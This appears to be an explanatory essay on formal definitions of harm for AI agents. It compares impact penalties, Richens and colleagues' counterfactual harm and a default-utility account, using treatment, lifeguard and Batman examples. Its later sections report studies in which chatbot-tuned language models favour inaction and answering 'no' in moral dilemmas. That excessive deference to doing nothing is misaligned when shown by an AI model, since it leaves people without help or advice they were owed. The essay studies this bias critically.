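Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients, and half of the other 40% recover on their own, so its survival rate is 80%, the same as treatment 2's. But Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

How many such patients treatment 2 kills depends on who has the allergy. In the paper's model, half of all patients are robust enough to survive the disease untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The three traits are independent of one another. Out of 100 patients, on average:

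| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lived untreated, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |

Compared with treatment 1, treatment 2 saves ten more of the patients whom the disease would have killed, but it kills ten who would have survived without treatment.

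### Why an impact penalty can't separate them

A penalty computed from expected attainable utility gives both treatments the same score. The proof is short but isn't from the paper, which doesn't discuss AUP.

Suppose the treatments affect the agent's auxiliary goals only by determining whether the patient lives. When results are uncertain, $Q_g$ is an average over the possible outcomes, so for every goal $g$

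$$Q_g(s, T_1) = 0.8\,V_g(\text{alive}) + 0.2\,V_g(\text{dead}) = Q_g(s, T_2).$$

Since the two numbers are equal for every goal, both treatments get the same penalty, whichever baseline the designer picks and whether or not the penalty includes gains. If six of ten goals depend on the patient, the goals are worth 7 on average when the agent does nothing and 8.8 after either treatment. Turner and colleagues' formula gives both treatments an absolute penalty of 1.8 before scaling, and a loss-only penalty would be 0 for both.

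Even if the agent had a perfect model of the disease and knew exactly how many patients have each combination of traits, it would lose that information when it took the average. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' formula has the same limitation, because the patient's expected future reward is the same under either treatment.

The proof assumes that both kinds of death leave the agent with the same options. A pathologist could tell the deaths apart, so an auxiliary goal might also score them differently. But a random goal is as likely to score the allergic death higher as lower, and if a designer wrote a goal specifically to penalise allergic deaths, the distinction would come from the designer rather than from the impact measure.

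### Comparing each patient with the same patient untreated

Richens and colleagues compare outcomes for each individual, then average the results. This requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and some noise, which stands for everything else that affects it. Here the noise consists of the patient's three traits. These stay the same whatever the doctor does, so the model also gives the outcome he would have had under a treatment he didn't receive.

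The designer then chooses a default action $\bar a$, which in this example is no treatment. Harm is the amount by which somebody is worse off than they would have been under the default, and it can't be negative:

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P\big(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y\big)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $a$ is the action, $x$ is the context (such as the patient's medical history), $y$ is what actually happened, and $y^*$ is what might have happened under the default action. $U$ is the patient's utility, which we can set at 1 for living and 0 for dying.

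If a patient dies after treatment 2, he must have been allergic, but we learn nothing about whether he was robust. He would have had a 50% chance of living untreated, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Treatment 1 fails only in patients who weren't robust, so its expected harm is 0.

Krakovna and colleagues came close to this idea when they suggested using the same random numbers in the agent's run and the reference run. In this example, that would mean putting the same patient in both.

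The last step is to subtract the harm from the utility, which gives the harm-penalised utility:

$$V(a,x,y) = U(a,x,y) - \lambda\, h(a,x,y).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the agent's harm aversion (it is not the $\lambda$ in AUP). On average, treatment 1 scores 0.8, treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ and no treatment scores 0.5. The agent prefers treatment 1 whenever $\lambda$ is above zero. If treatment 1 is unavailable, the agent uses treatment 2 as long as $\lambda$ is below 3.

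With doing nothing as the default, this formula also separates killing from letting die. If somebody is safe, killing them lowers the agent's score by 1 for lost utility and by another $\lambda$ for harm. If somebody is about to die and the agent fails to save them, the agent only misses a gain of 1, and saving them adds no harm. This roughly matches Foot's view that we have a duty to aid and a stricter duty not to injure. Unlike AUP, however, the formula requires a specification of what is good for the patient.

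The formula also counts only half of the allergic deaths. The disease would have killed the other ten patients in every hundred who die of the allergy, so the formula excludes their deaths, just as Donagan's test excused the SS officer. For such cases, the paper offers a path-specific version of harm, which lets the analyst ignore the fact that one person's action prevented another's. This version would compare Franz's torture with a world in which neither he nor Hans tortures the prisoner, but the analyst has to decide when to use it.

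### What the theorems establish

The first theorem in the paper splits the advantage of an action over the default into expected benefit $b$ and expected harm $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \bar a] = \mathbb{E}[b \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid a].$$

Each individual's change in utility is either all benefit or all harm, so the average change is the average benefit minus the average harm. This is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximises expected utility responds only to the difference, which is 0.3 for both treatments.

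Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful because treatment 1 is available. Their second theorem is that an agent maximising harm-penalised utility never chooses a strictly harmful action if $\lambda$ is positive, because the less harmful action has a higher score.

The third theorem concerns agents that maximise expected utility. If the default action and some other action can each turn out better than the other, the world could change so that a strictly harmful action maximises expected utility. The proof constructs a world where the two actions have equal expected utility and succeed or fail independently. The other action sometimes fails when the default would have succeeded, so it has some expected harm, while the default has none. But the agent in this proof is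 indifferent between the two actions and needn't choose the harmful one, so the abstract's phrase "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" is somewhat too strong for this result.

An extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2 could help only as long as treatment 2 is the harmful one. If the treatments swapped roles, treatment 1 would cure 80% and kill 20%, while treatment 2 would cure 60% and leave the rest alone. Both would still save 80%, so an agent retrained on the new survival data would keep avoiding treatment 2, even though it would now be harmless.

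The fourth theorem generalises this problem to every objective that averages a score over actual outcomes. If the default and two other actions have overlapping ranges of utility, some change in the world makes the objective strictly harmful. The proof constructs two worlds with identical outcome statistics, but the more harmful action in one is the less harmful action in the other. The objective ranks the actions the same way in both worlds, so its ranking must be wrong in at least one. The theorem shows only that such worlds exist, not how likely an agent is to encounter one.

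### Alice's investment and a drug dose

Aversion to risk isn't a substitute for aversion to harm. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and give her $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. Depending on the size of the penalty, it either enlarges the investment or cancels it, because the penalty counts the market's fluctuations as if the assistant had caused them.

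If the default is to leave the investment alone, a harm-averse assistant makes the trade when $\lambda$ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 would become a loss of $2,000. A positive $\lambda$ is therefore not enough to make an agent cautious.

Richens and colleagues also applied their method to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The model, from a meta-analysis of randomised trials, predicts how much a daily dose reduces symptoms. The default was no drug, and utility was the reduction in symptoms. The dose that reduced symptoms most on average was 19.3 mg a day. With $\lambda = 100$, the method chose 17.3 mg. Near the 19.3 mg dose, giving up 0.2% of the benefit halved the expected harm, and giving up 2% reduced it by 90%.

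These percentages look larger than the underlying amounts. With the paper's formula and parameters, the expected improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, while the expected harm is about 0.005 points, so even a $\lambda$ of 100 lowers the dose by only 2 mg. Symptoms are the only outcome in the model, so it leaves out side effects, and nobody has tested the lower doses on patients as part of this work.

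The harm figure depends on an assumption that no trial can check. The model includes random variation unrelated to the dose, and the assumption is that each patient would have had exactly the same variation without the drug, so it cancels out of the comparison.

### What a trial can't measure

Each patient in a trial receives only one treatment, so nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient under another. If 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment 2, its expected harm could be anything from 0, if the disease would have killed all the allergic patients, to 0.2, if it would have killed none of them. Treatment 1 has the same survival rate as treatment 2, so its expected harm has the same possible range. The specific harm figures of 0 and 0.1 come from the description of how the treatments work.

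When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit on harm in the penalty, so that the agent never accepts a worse ratio of harm to benefit than its $\lambda$ allows. But the upper limit is 0.2 for both treatments, so they again receive the same penalty. Data that predicted who would survive untreated, or who was allergic, could narrow the range of possible harm.

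*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses utilities that depend on what would have happened under every available action. Outcome data can determine the average of such a utility only if the utility is additive, meaning it is a sum of separate terms, one for each action's outcome. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows that, with three or more options, additive utilities can express some preferences that ordinary ones can't. But their averages stay the same when the two treatments swap roles, because the swap changes only how the outcomes combine within each patient. So no measure that relies on outcome data alone can identify which treatment kills people who would have lived.

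In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) apply a similar penalty to agents that choose treatments over time. The penalty is a multiple of the harm rate, the proportion of patients who do worse than they would have under a reference treatment. In their example of four patients at two time steps, giving everyone surgery both times yields a total outcome of 30 and a harm rate of one half. Switching to medication at the second step lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

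The harm rate in their method depends on the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments, which can't be determined from the data. Suppose one treatment is better by one standard deviation on average, and outcomes vary equally under both. Their formula then gives a harm rate of about 24% if the outcomes are uncorrelated and about 1% if the correlation is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations to see whether the conclusions hold.

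Outsiders have similar difficulty finding out how much harm an AI *thinks* it is causing. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an observer can infer this only approximately from the AI's behaviour.

### Choosing the more dangerous gun

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) object to giving harms more weight than benefits. They imagine someone who must play Russian roulette with either a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun, each holding one bullet. Anyone who wants to live should choose the seven-chamber gun, but they show that a utility that gives harms more weight can favour the six-chamber gun.

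Harm-penalised utility can lead to the same bad choice. Suppose the six-chamber gun is the default and the two spins are independent. Choosing the seven-chamber gun raises the chance of survival by 1/42, but with probability 5/42 it kills a player who would have survived with the other gun. The agent therefore chooses the six-chamber gun if $\lambda$ is above 0.2. If the seven-chamber gun is the default, the agent chooses that one.

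Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest treating each possible outcome as a chance of survival and comparing the chances. The seven-chamber gun then causes no harm, because a 6/7 chance of survival is greater than 5/6. But in medicine the result depends on what counts as chance. If robustness is a fixed trait and the allergic reaction is bad luck, treatment 2 lowers a robust patient's chance of survival from 1 to 0.8, so the expected harm across all patients is still 0.1. If both are luck, treatment 2 raises every patient's chance from 0.5 to 0.8, and the harm is 0. Koch and colleagues also find more than one way to carry out the proposal.

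They also defend the lopsided weights. They use the same probabilities in an example where a judge can release an arrested person or impose cash bail. Bail would prevent about 14% of people from being rearrested but cause about 12% to be rearrested who otherwise wouldn't have been. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the second group. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as the preferences are about what would happen under every option and not just what does happen.

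Another objection comes from Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*. They describe three hypothetical ways of managing latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active:

- With no treatment, one sixth of patients die and the rest still have the latent infection.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop an extensively drug-resistant infection.
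- With weak antibiotics, one sixth are cured without side effects and the rest develop an infection with less extensive resistance.

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones also help at least as many as they harm. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off. A clinic could therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, checking each time that the change helped at least as many patients as it harmed, and end up with a treatment that fails the same check against no treatment.

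This argument depends on how many people are harmed but not on how badly each is harmed. It also changes the default between comparisons. With a fixed default, harm-penalised utility assigns each treatment a single number, so the rankings can't be circular. But if the default is "current practice", it changes whenever practice changes.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful only if it lowers average utility. This avoids circular rankings and doesn't require knowing what would have happened to each patient. But treatments 1 and 2 score equally under this definition, so it can't explain why doctors would prefer the first.

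### A default for each step, and for each doctor

For agents that act over many steps, Richens and colleagues subtract $\lambda h$ from the reward at every step. They calculate the harm $h$ by comparing the immediate reward with the immediate reward the default action would have brought from the same state. This amounts to a stepwise baseline without rollouts, so it also misses slow poison, for which $h$ is 0 at every step unless the default action is an antidote. The agent still loses the reward for the victim's later life, but it loses no more than it would by letting him die.

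Even for a single decision, the default can reverse the ranking of the two treatments. The table gives the expected harm of each option in the paper's model:

| Default | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

If treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 becomes the harmful one, because it does not cure some patients whom treatment 2 would have cured. Since the two have equal survival rates, any harm-averse agent would then choose treatment 2.

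Richens and colleagues argue that questions about harm usually imply a default action, just as asking whether a drug works usually implies a comparison with a placebo, but they don't offer a general method for choosing the default. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action, but someone still has to choose that level.

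In one example in *Counterfactual harm*, a bystander with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated. In another, a doctor does the same although clinical guidelines require treatment 1. The bystander's default action is no treatment, so his expected harm is 0. The doctor's default action is treatment 1, so her expected harm is 0.3. The formula gives different results for the same omission only because someone has already decided who had a duty to act.

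## The golf clubs and the neighbour's plants: when an omission counts as harm

Duties like the doctor's also matter when much less is at stake. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, yet hardly anybody would say that Batman harmed him. Suppose instead that a man doesn't water his neighbour's plants while she is away, and they die. Most people would say he harmed her if he had promised to water them, but just didn't help if he hadn't.

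An impact penalty with an inaction baseline is 0 for all of these omissions, because it compares doing nothing with doing nothing. The counterfactual comparative account, a popular theory of harm among philosophers, instead counts too many omissions as harm. It treats an act as harmful if the person would have been better off had the agent done something else, so Batman harms Robin by keeping the clubs. Bradley thought such problems so serious that he called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions.

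*A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, keeps the notion but uses a broader test of causation and adds a default utility, which is a level of wellbeing that the person could normally expect. An outcome at or above that level is never a harm.

### Cause, contrast and default

The definition uses a structural causal model, like the one Richens and colleagues used for the two treatments. One variable, $O$, describes the outcome for the person, and $U(O)$ is its utility, from 0 to 1. Suppose $X = x$ happened and the outcome was $o$. Then $X = x$ *rather than* $x'$ caused $o$ *rather than* $o'$ if three conditions hold:

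1. $X = x$ and $O = o$ both happened.
2. Changing $X$ to $x'$ in the model gives $o'$, and we may hold any other variables at the values they really had.
3. $X$ contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it would do.

The second condition is the important one. Writing $M$ for the model, $c$ for the background circumstances and $W = w$ for the facts we hold fixed, it is

$$(M, c) \models [X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\,(O = o').$$

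Holding facts fixed solves the problem of Franz, an SS officer who tortured a prisoner to death when his colleague Hans would have done so if Franz hadn't. If we remove only Franz, the prisoner still dies. If we also hold fixed the fact that Hans did not torture anyone, the prisoner lives, so Franz caused the death. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with Batman, who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body.

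$X$ can also be the absence of an action. An event then harms somebody if there is an alternative $x'$ and an outcome $o'$ such that

$$\text{H1: } U(o) < d,$$

$$\text{H2: } x \text{ rather than } x' \text{ caused } o \text{ rather than } o', \text{ and } U(o) < U(o').$$

Here $d$ is the default utility. The harm is *strict* if the person would also have been at least as well off under $x'$ with nothing held fixed (H3).

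Both omissions have the same simple causal structure. Robin has clubs if Batman gives them to him, and the plants live if the man waters them. In each case, a different choice would have led to the better outcome, so H2 holds. If we give the worse outcome a utility of 0 and the better one a utility of 1, only the default differs:

| Omission | Actual utility | Utility with the other choice | Default | Harm? |
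|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batman keeps the clubs | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Batman keeps them from his caddy, who gets a set every season | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| The man never promised to water the plants | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| The man promised and forgot | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* introduces the caddy variation but mentions the plants only in passing, as an omission that its definition can handle, so the last two rows are a reconstruction.

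The default also has to reflect who owns what. If the clubs belonged to Robin and Batman stole them, Robin would again end up without clubs, and with a default of 0 the theft would count as harmless. The default has to be 1 because the clubs are Robin's, and saying so is a judgement about property rights. Persson and Savulescu objected to McMahan's account of withdrawing aid because it relied on a similar judgement.

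Using one default for the whole situation creates another difficulty. Suppose any of ten neighbours could have watered the plants. Each neighbour's inaction is a cause of the plants' death, since the plants would have lived if that person had watered them. If one man's promise raises the owner's default to 1, the definition implies that all ten harmed her. To blame only the man who promised, we need a separate model for each neighbour, with a default that reflects what that neighbour owed her.

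### Why falling below the default isn't enough

The default settles many cases, but Beckers and colleagues argue that causing an outcome below it is not enough to count as harm. For some diseases there is no permanent cure, and the best a surgeon can do is give temporary relief. If the default is good health, a successful operation still leaves the patient below it, but it would be odd to say that the surgeon harmed the patient.

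Their other example comes from the philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg. Barney has a painful disease and can take Pill A on Monday and Pill B on Tuesday. Both pills together would cure him completely, Pill A alone would cure him partially, and Pill B alone wouldn't help. Barney wrongly believes that Pill A alone is a complete cure, so he takes it and skips Pill B.

Suppose the default is a complete cure. Taking Pill A caused a partial cure, which is worse than the default, so the shorter definition implies that Pill A harmed him. The full definition includes a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Without Pill A he would not have been cured at all, so H2 fails and Pill A did not harm him.

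By the same test, skipping Pill B did harm Barney. Taking both pills would have cured him completely, so the omission caused an outcome that was worse than the alternative and below the default. Barney made an honest mistake, but he still harmed himself under this definition, which does not depend on blame.

### Default actions and default utilities

Richens and colleagues define harm relative to a default action, so an agent who takes that action never counts as causing harm. Beckers and colleagues object with the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient, who then has a very rare allergic reaction far worse than his original condition. The doctor did nothing wrong, but she clearly harmed him. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines and the guidelines recommend the drug, the harm is 0 under Richens and colleagues' definition. A default utility avoids this result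 because it need not be the utility of any particular action.

A defender of default actions could reply that we don't have to use the guidelines as the default. We should compare the drug with no drug if we want to know whether it hurt the patient, and compare the doctor with one who follows the guidelines if we want to know whether she fell short. These are different questions, so getting different answers isn't a defect.

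The two treatments suggest a stronger reply. If the default utility is that of being alive, and harm is measured by the deaths that another available option would have prevented, the two treatments are equally harmful. In every hundred patients, treatment 1 fails to save 20, of whom treatment 2 would have cured 16. Treatment 2 kills 20, of whom treatment 1 would have left 16 alive. Yet doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived untreated.

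The full definition might distinguish the treatments, since it also counts deaths that would have happened anyway, but the result depends on which variables the model contains. A designer could also set each patient's default to what would have happened without treatment. This restores the preference for treatment 1, but only by bringing back a default action.

Beckers and colleagues also object that Richens and colleagues handle cases like Franz's by letting the analyst choose which causal paths to count. They accept that this gives the right answers in the examples they checked, but think the choice needs a principled rule. However, their own definition also leaves the analyst a lot of freedom. In one of their examples, Veronica saves Betty from drowning by grabbing her arm, which breaks. If the model's only options are this rescue and no rescue, Veronica did no harm. If it also includes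 a rescue that doesn't break the arm, the answer depends on whether Betty's default is being unhurt or drowning. They say reasonable people can disagree about which rescues to include and which default to use.

### Charging the lifeguard

Impact penalties have trouble with people whose job is to act. Earlier, a robot lifeguard that let a swimmer drown scored 0 under either inaction baseline, just like a stranger walking past. A default utility could separate them. Suppose a designer charges an agent for every strict harm, and sets the charge at

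$$\min\{d,\, U(o')\} - U(o),$$

which is how far the person ends up below either the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower. This formula is only an illustration. Beckers and colleagues develop a quantitative account in a separate paper, where they argue that simply adding up everyone's harms, weighted by probability, isn't always appropriate.

The penalty should apply only to strict harm, as another of their examples shows. An autonomous car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car, but its designers assume that Bob, the driver, needs 10 seconds to take over. It swerves into a safety fence and injures Bob, who would have been hurt much more in the collision. If we hold fixed that the collision didn't happen, the swerve caused his injury, so it counts as harm. But it isn't strict harm, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob might reply that he could have avoided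 both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the harm is strict.

If the swimmer's utility is 1 when she lives and 0 when she drowns, the charges are:

| What happens | Her default | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| A lifeguard who could save her does nothing | 1 | 1 |
| A lifeguard who can't reach her in time does nothing | 1 | 0 |
| A passer-by who could save her walks on | 0 | 0 |
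| Either of them saves her | 1 or 0 | 0 |
| A passer-by drowns her when she was safe | 1 | 1 |

This is better than AUP because it penalises the lifeguard's inaction and never penalises a successful rescue that leaves her unhurt. It would also handle the car at the red light, because failing to brake can be a cause of the pedestrian's death even if the car was already moving.

But suppose the passer-by finds her already drowning and holds her under, as Rachels's Jones was prepared to do with his cousin. The causal part of the definition correctly counts him as a cause of her death, because we can hold fixed that she didn't drown on her own. But if her default is still 0, H1 fails and he receives no penalty. The designer has to set the default at 0 if he walks on and at 1 if he holds her under. The paper allows this, since the default can depend on the circumstances, and in these models the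 circumstances determine what everyone does. But then the distinction between killing and letting die comes from the designer rather than the definition.

The other defaults require moral judgement too. France and Germany make it a crime to fail to help someone in danger when helping is easy, so a designer there might also set the default at 1 for the passer-by. Beckers and colleagues also describe a hospital whose AI system overlooks an operable brain tumour. The patient dies, and his family argues that a human would probably have found the tumour. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate overall, so using it was the best policy. The two sides disagree about the default, and the definition helps only by making the disagreement precise.

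Krakovna wanted baselines to describe what happens by default rather than what ought to happen, partly so that designers wouldn't have to judge what ought to happen in each environment. A default utility requires designers to make those judgements.

### Asking a language model who owes what

An agent might instead learn the defaults from ordinary behaviour, which is sometimes a good guide. American waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, so Beckers and colleagues find it plausible that a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter. Leaving nothing does no harm in European countries where nobody expects a tip. An agent could learn this difference from payment records, but it would have more trouble learning from behaviour alone what a promise to one neighbour requires.

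Language models are trained on a great deal of text about promises, jobs and emergencies, so a designer might ask one to fill in the defaults, but it would need to judge omissions sensibly. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with people. In their first study, 285 people from a representative American sample answered 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were conflicts between moral rules and good consequences, and nine were about self-interest and the common good. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced.

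In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The difference was also large in questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate that benefits many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

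Cheung and colleagues found the bias again in two preregistered studies with 474 and 491 people, the second using everyday dilemmas from Reddit. In the final study, they compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the bias. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version showed a strong omission bias, but neither the version without fine-tuning nor one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did. One family of models is weak evidence, but if the result holds for others, a designer might get better defaults from a model without chatbot training.

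*OMIT the Action*, which poses each dilemma twice with the default reversed, covers more models and has 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can end the suffering of a deer that the agent has hit with a car, and either waits to be told or will go ahead unless the agent objects. Besides omission bias, the test measures action bias, which means intervening both times. These are some of the results:

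| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

These rates are higher than they would be for typical dilemmas. The researchers had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher and kept only scenarios in which at least two of the five consistently wanted opposite outcomes. Across the eight models in the main test, the average rate of omission bias was 30% on the chosen scenarios and about 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

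The models' answers also depended heavily on the prompt. Asking the eight models to think step by step lowered their average omission bias from 30% to 14%, but raised their action bias from about 6% to 14%. Asking them to imagine the situation with the default reversed, which was meant to help, raised omission bias to 57%. A designer who used such answers to set the defaults could therefore change who counts as harmed by rewording the prompt.

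Models also differ in how readily they recommend harming one person to save others. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, about two trolley cases 1,000 times each. GPT-4o recommended pulling a lever to divert the trolley 41.5% of the time and never recommended pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. o1-mini recommended pulling the lever 99.2% of the time and pushing the man 40.1% of the time. Group discussion doesn't remove such differences. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that discussion made Qwen3 and QwQ more willing to endorse action for the greater good, but Qwen2.5 less willing.

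### Does "no" mean "do nothing"?

*OMIT the Action* has a weakness in its format. The models must answer yes or no, and "no" means inaction in both versions of every scenario. A model that always answered "no" for reasons unrelated to morality would therefore score 100% for omission bias.

This is a realistic worry. Cheung and colleagues found that most of their models also leaned towards "no", so rewording a question could reverse the advice. 404 Media gives the average gap between "yes" and "no" answers as 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as minor as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case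 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects in 1.35 million trials with ten models and twenty dilemmas. The measure runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning off, scored −0.91 on the usual comparison of opposite questions. Of this, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from the order of the printed options. Its preference for rejecting or endorsing the proposal was close to zero. Some of the omission bias that *OMIT the Action* reports for the same model may therefore be a preference for the word "no".

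Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.6 Luna, with no reasoning, scored only −0.08 on the usual comparison, which hid a preference of 0.42 for endorsing whatever was proposed. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words and had another model classify it, the results agreed well with numerical ratings of the same options (median correlation 0.87). Ratings and free text are probably better ways to learn defaults from a language model.

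A designer could also state the norms and ask the model only to apply them. But in *CORDA* (2026), models followed a moral ranking given in the prompt more readily when this meant causing harm indirectly, with a lever, than when it meant a more direct act, in a transplant case. They may have been avoiding direct harm instead of applying the ranking. Most tests can't easily distinguish these explanations, because following the norm usually also does less harm. This was true of the main scenarios in *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), so the researchers built another 264 in which following the rule causes the harm.

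Even a genuine preference for inaction need not be a mistake. Quinn thought that doing harm requires a stronger reason than allowing it. Someone who agrees, and who finds the reasons for and against killing the deer evenly balanced, could refuse both to order the killing and to stop it. *OMIT the Action* would count those answers as bias, and it selects scenarios in which moral theories disagree, where the reasons are more likely to be balanced. It does say that its measure doesn't imply that action or inaction is morally better. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes the related point that correcting a model's cognitive biases requires deciding which ones it should have.

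None of these studies tested an impact penalty. With an inaction baseline, the formula gives doing nothing a score of 0, however well language models judge omissions. The findings matter only if a designer uses a model's judgements to set the defaults. A model that is too tolerant of inaction would probably set them too low, and might excuse the lifeguard as well as the passer-by.

The pairs in *OMIT the Action* change what happens by default and keep the rest of the situation the same, so they aren't designed to detect this mistake. A more useful test would describe the same drowning and the same failure to act several times, changing only whether the person on the bank is a lifeguard, a friend who promised to keep watch or a stranger.
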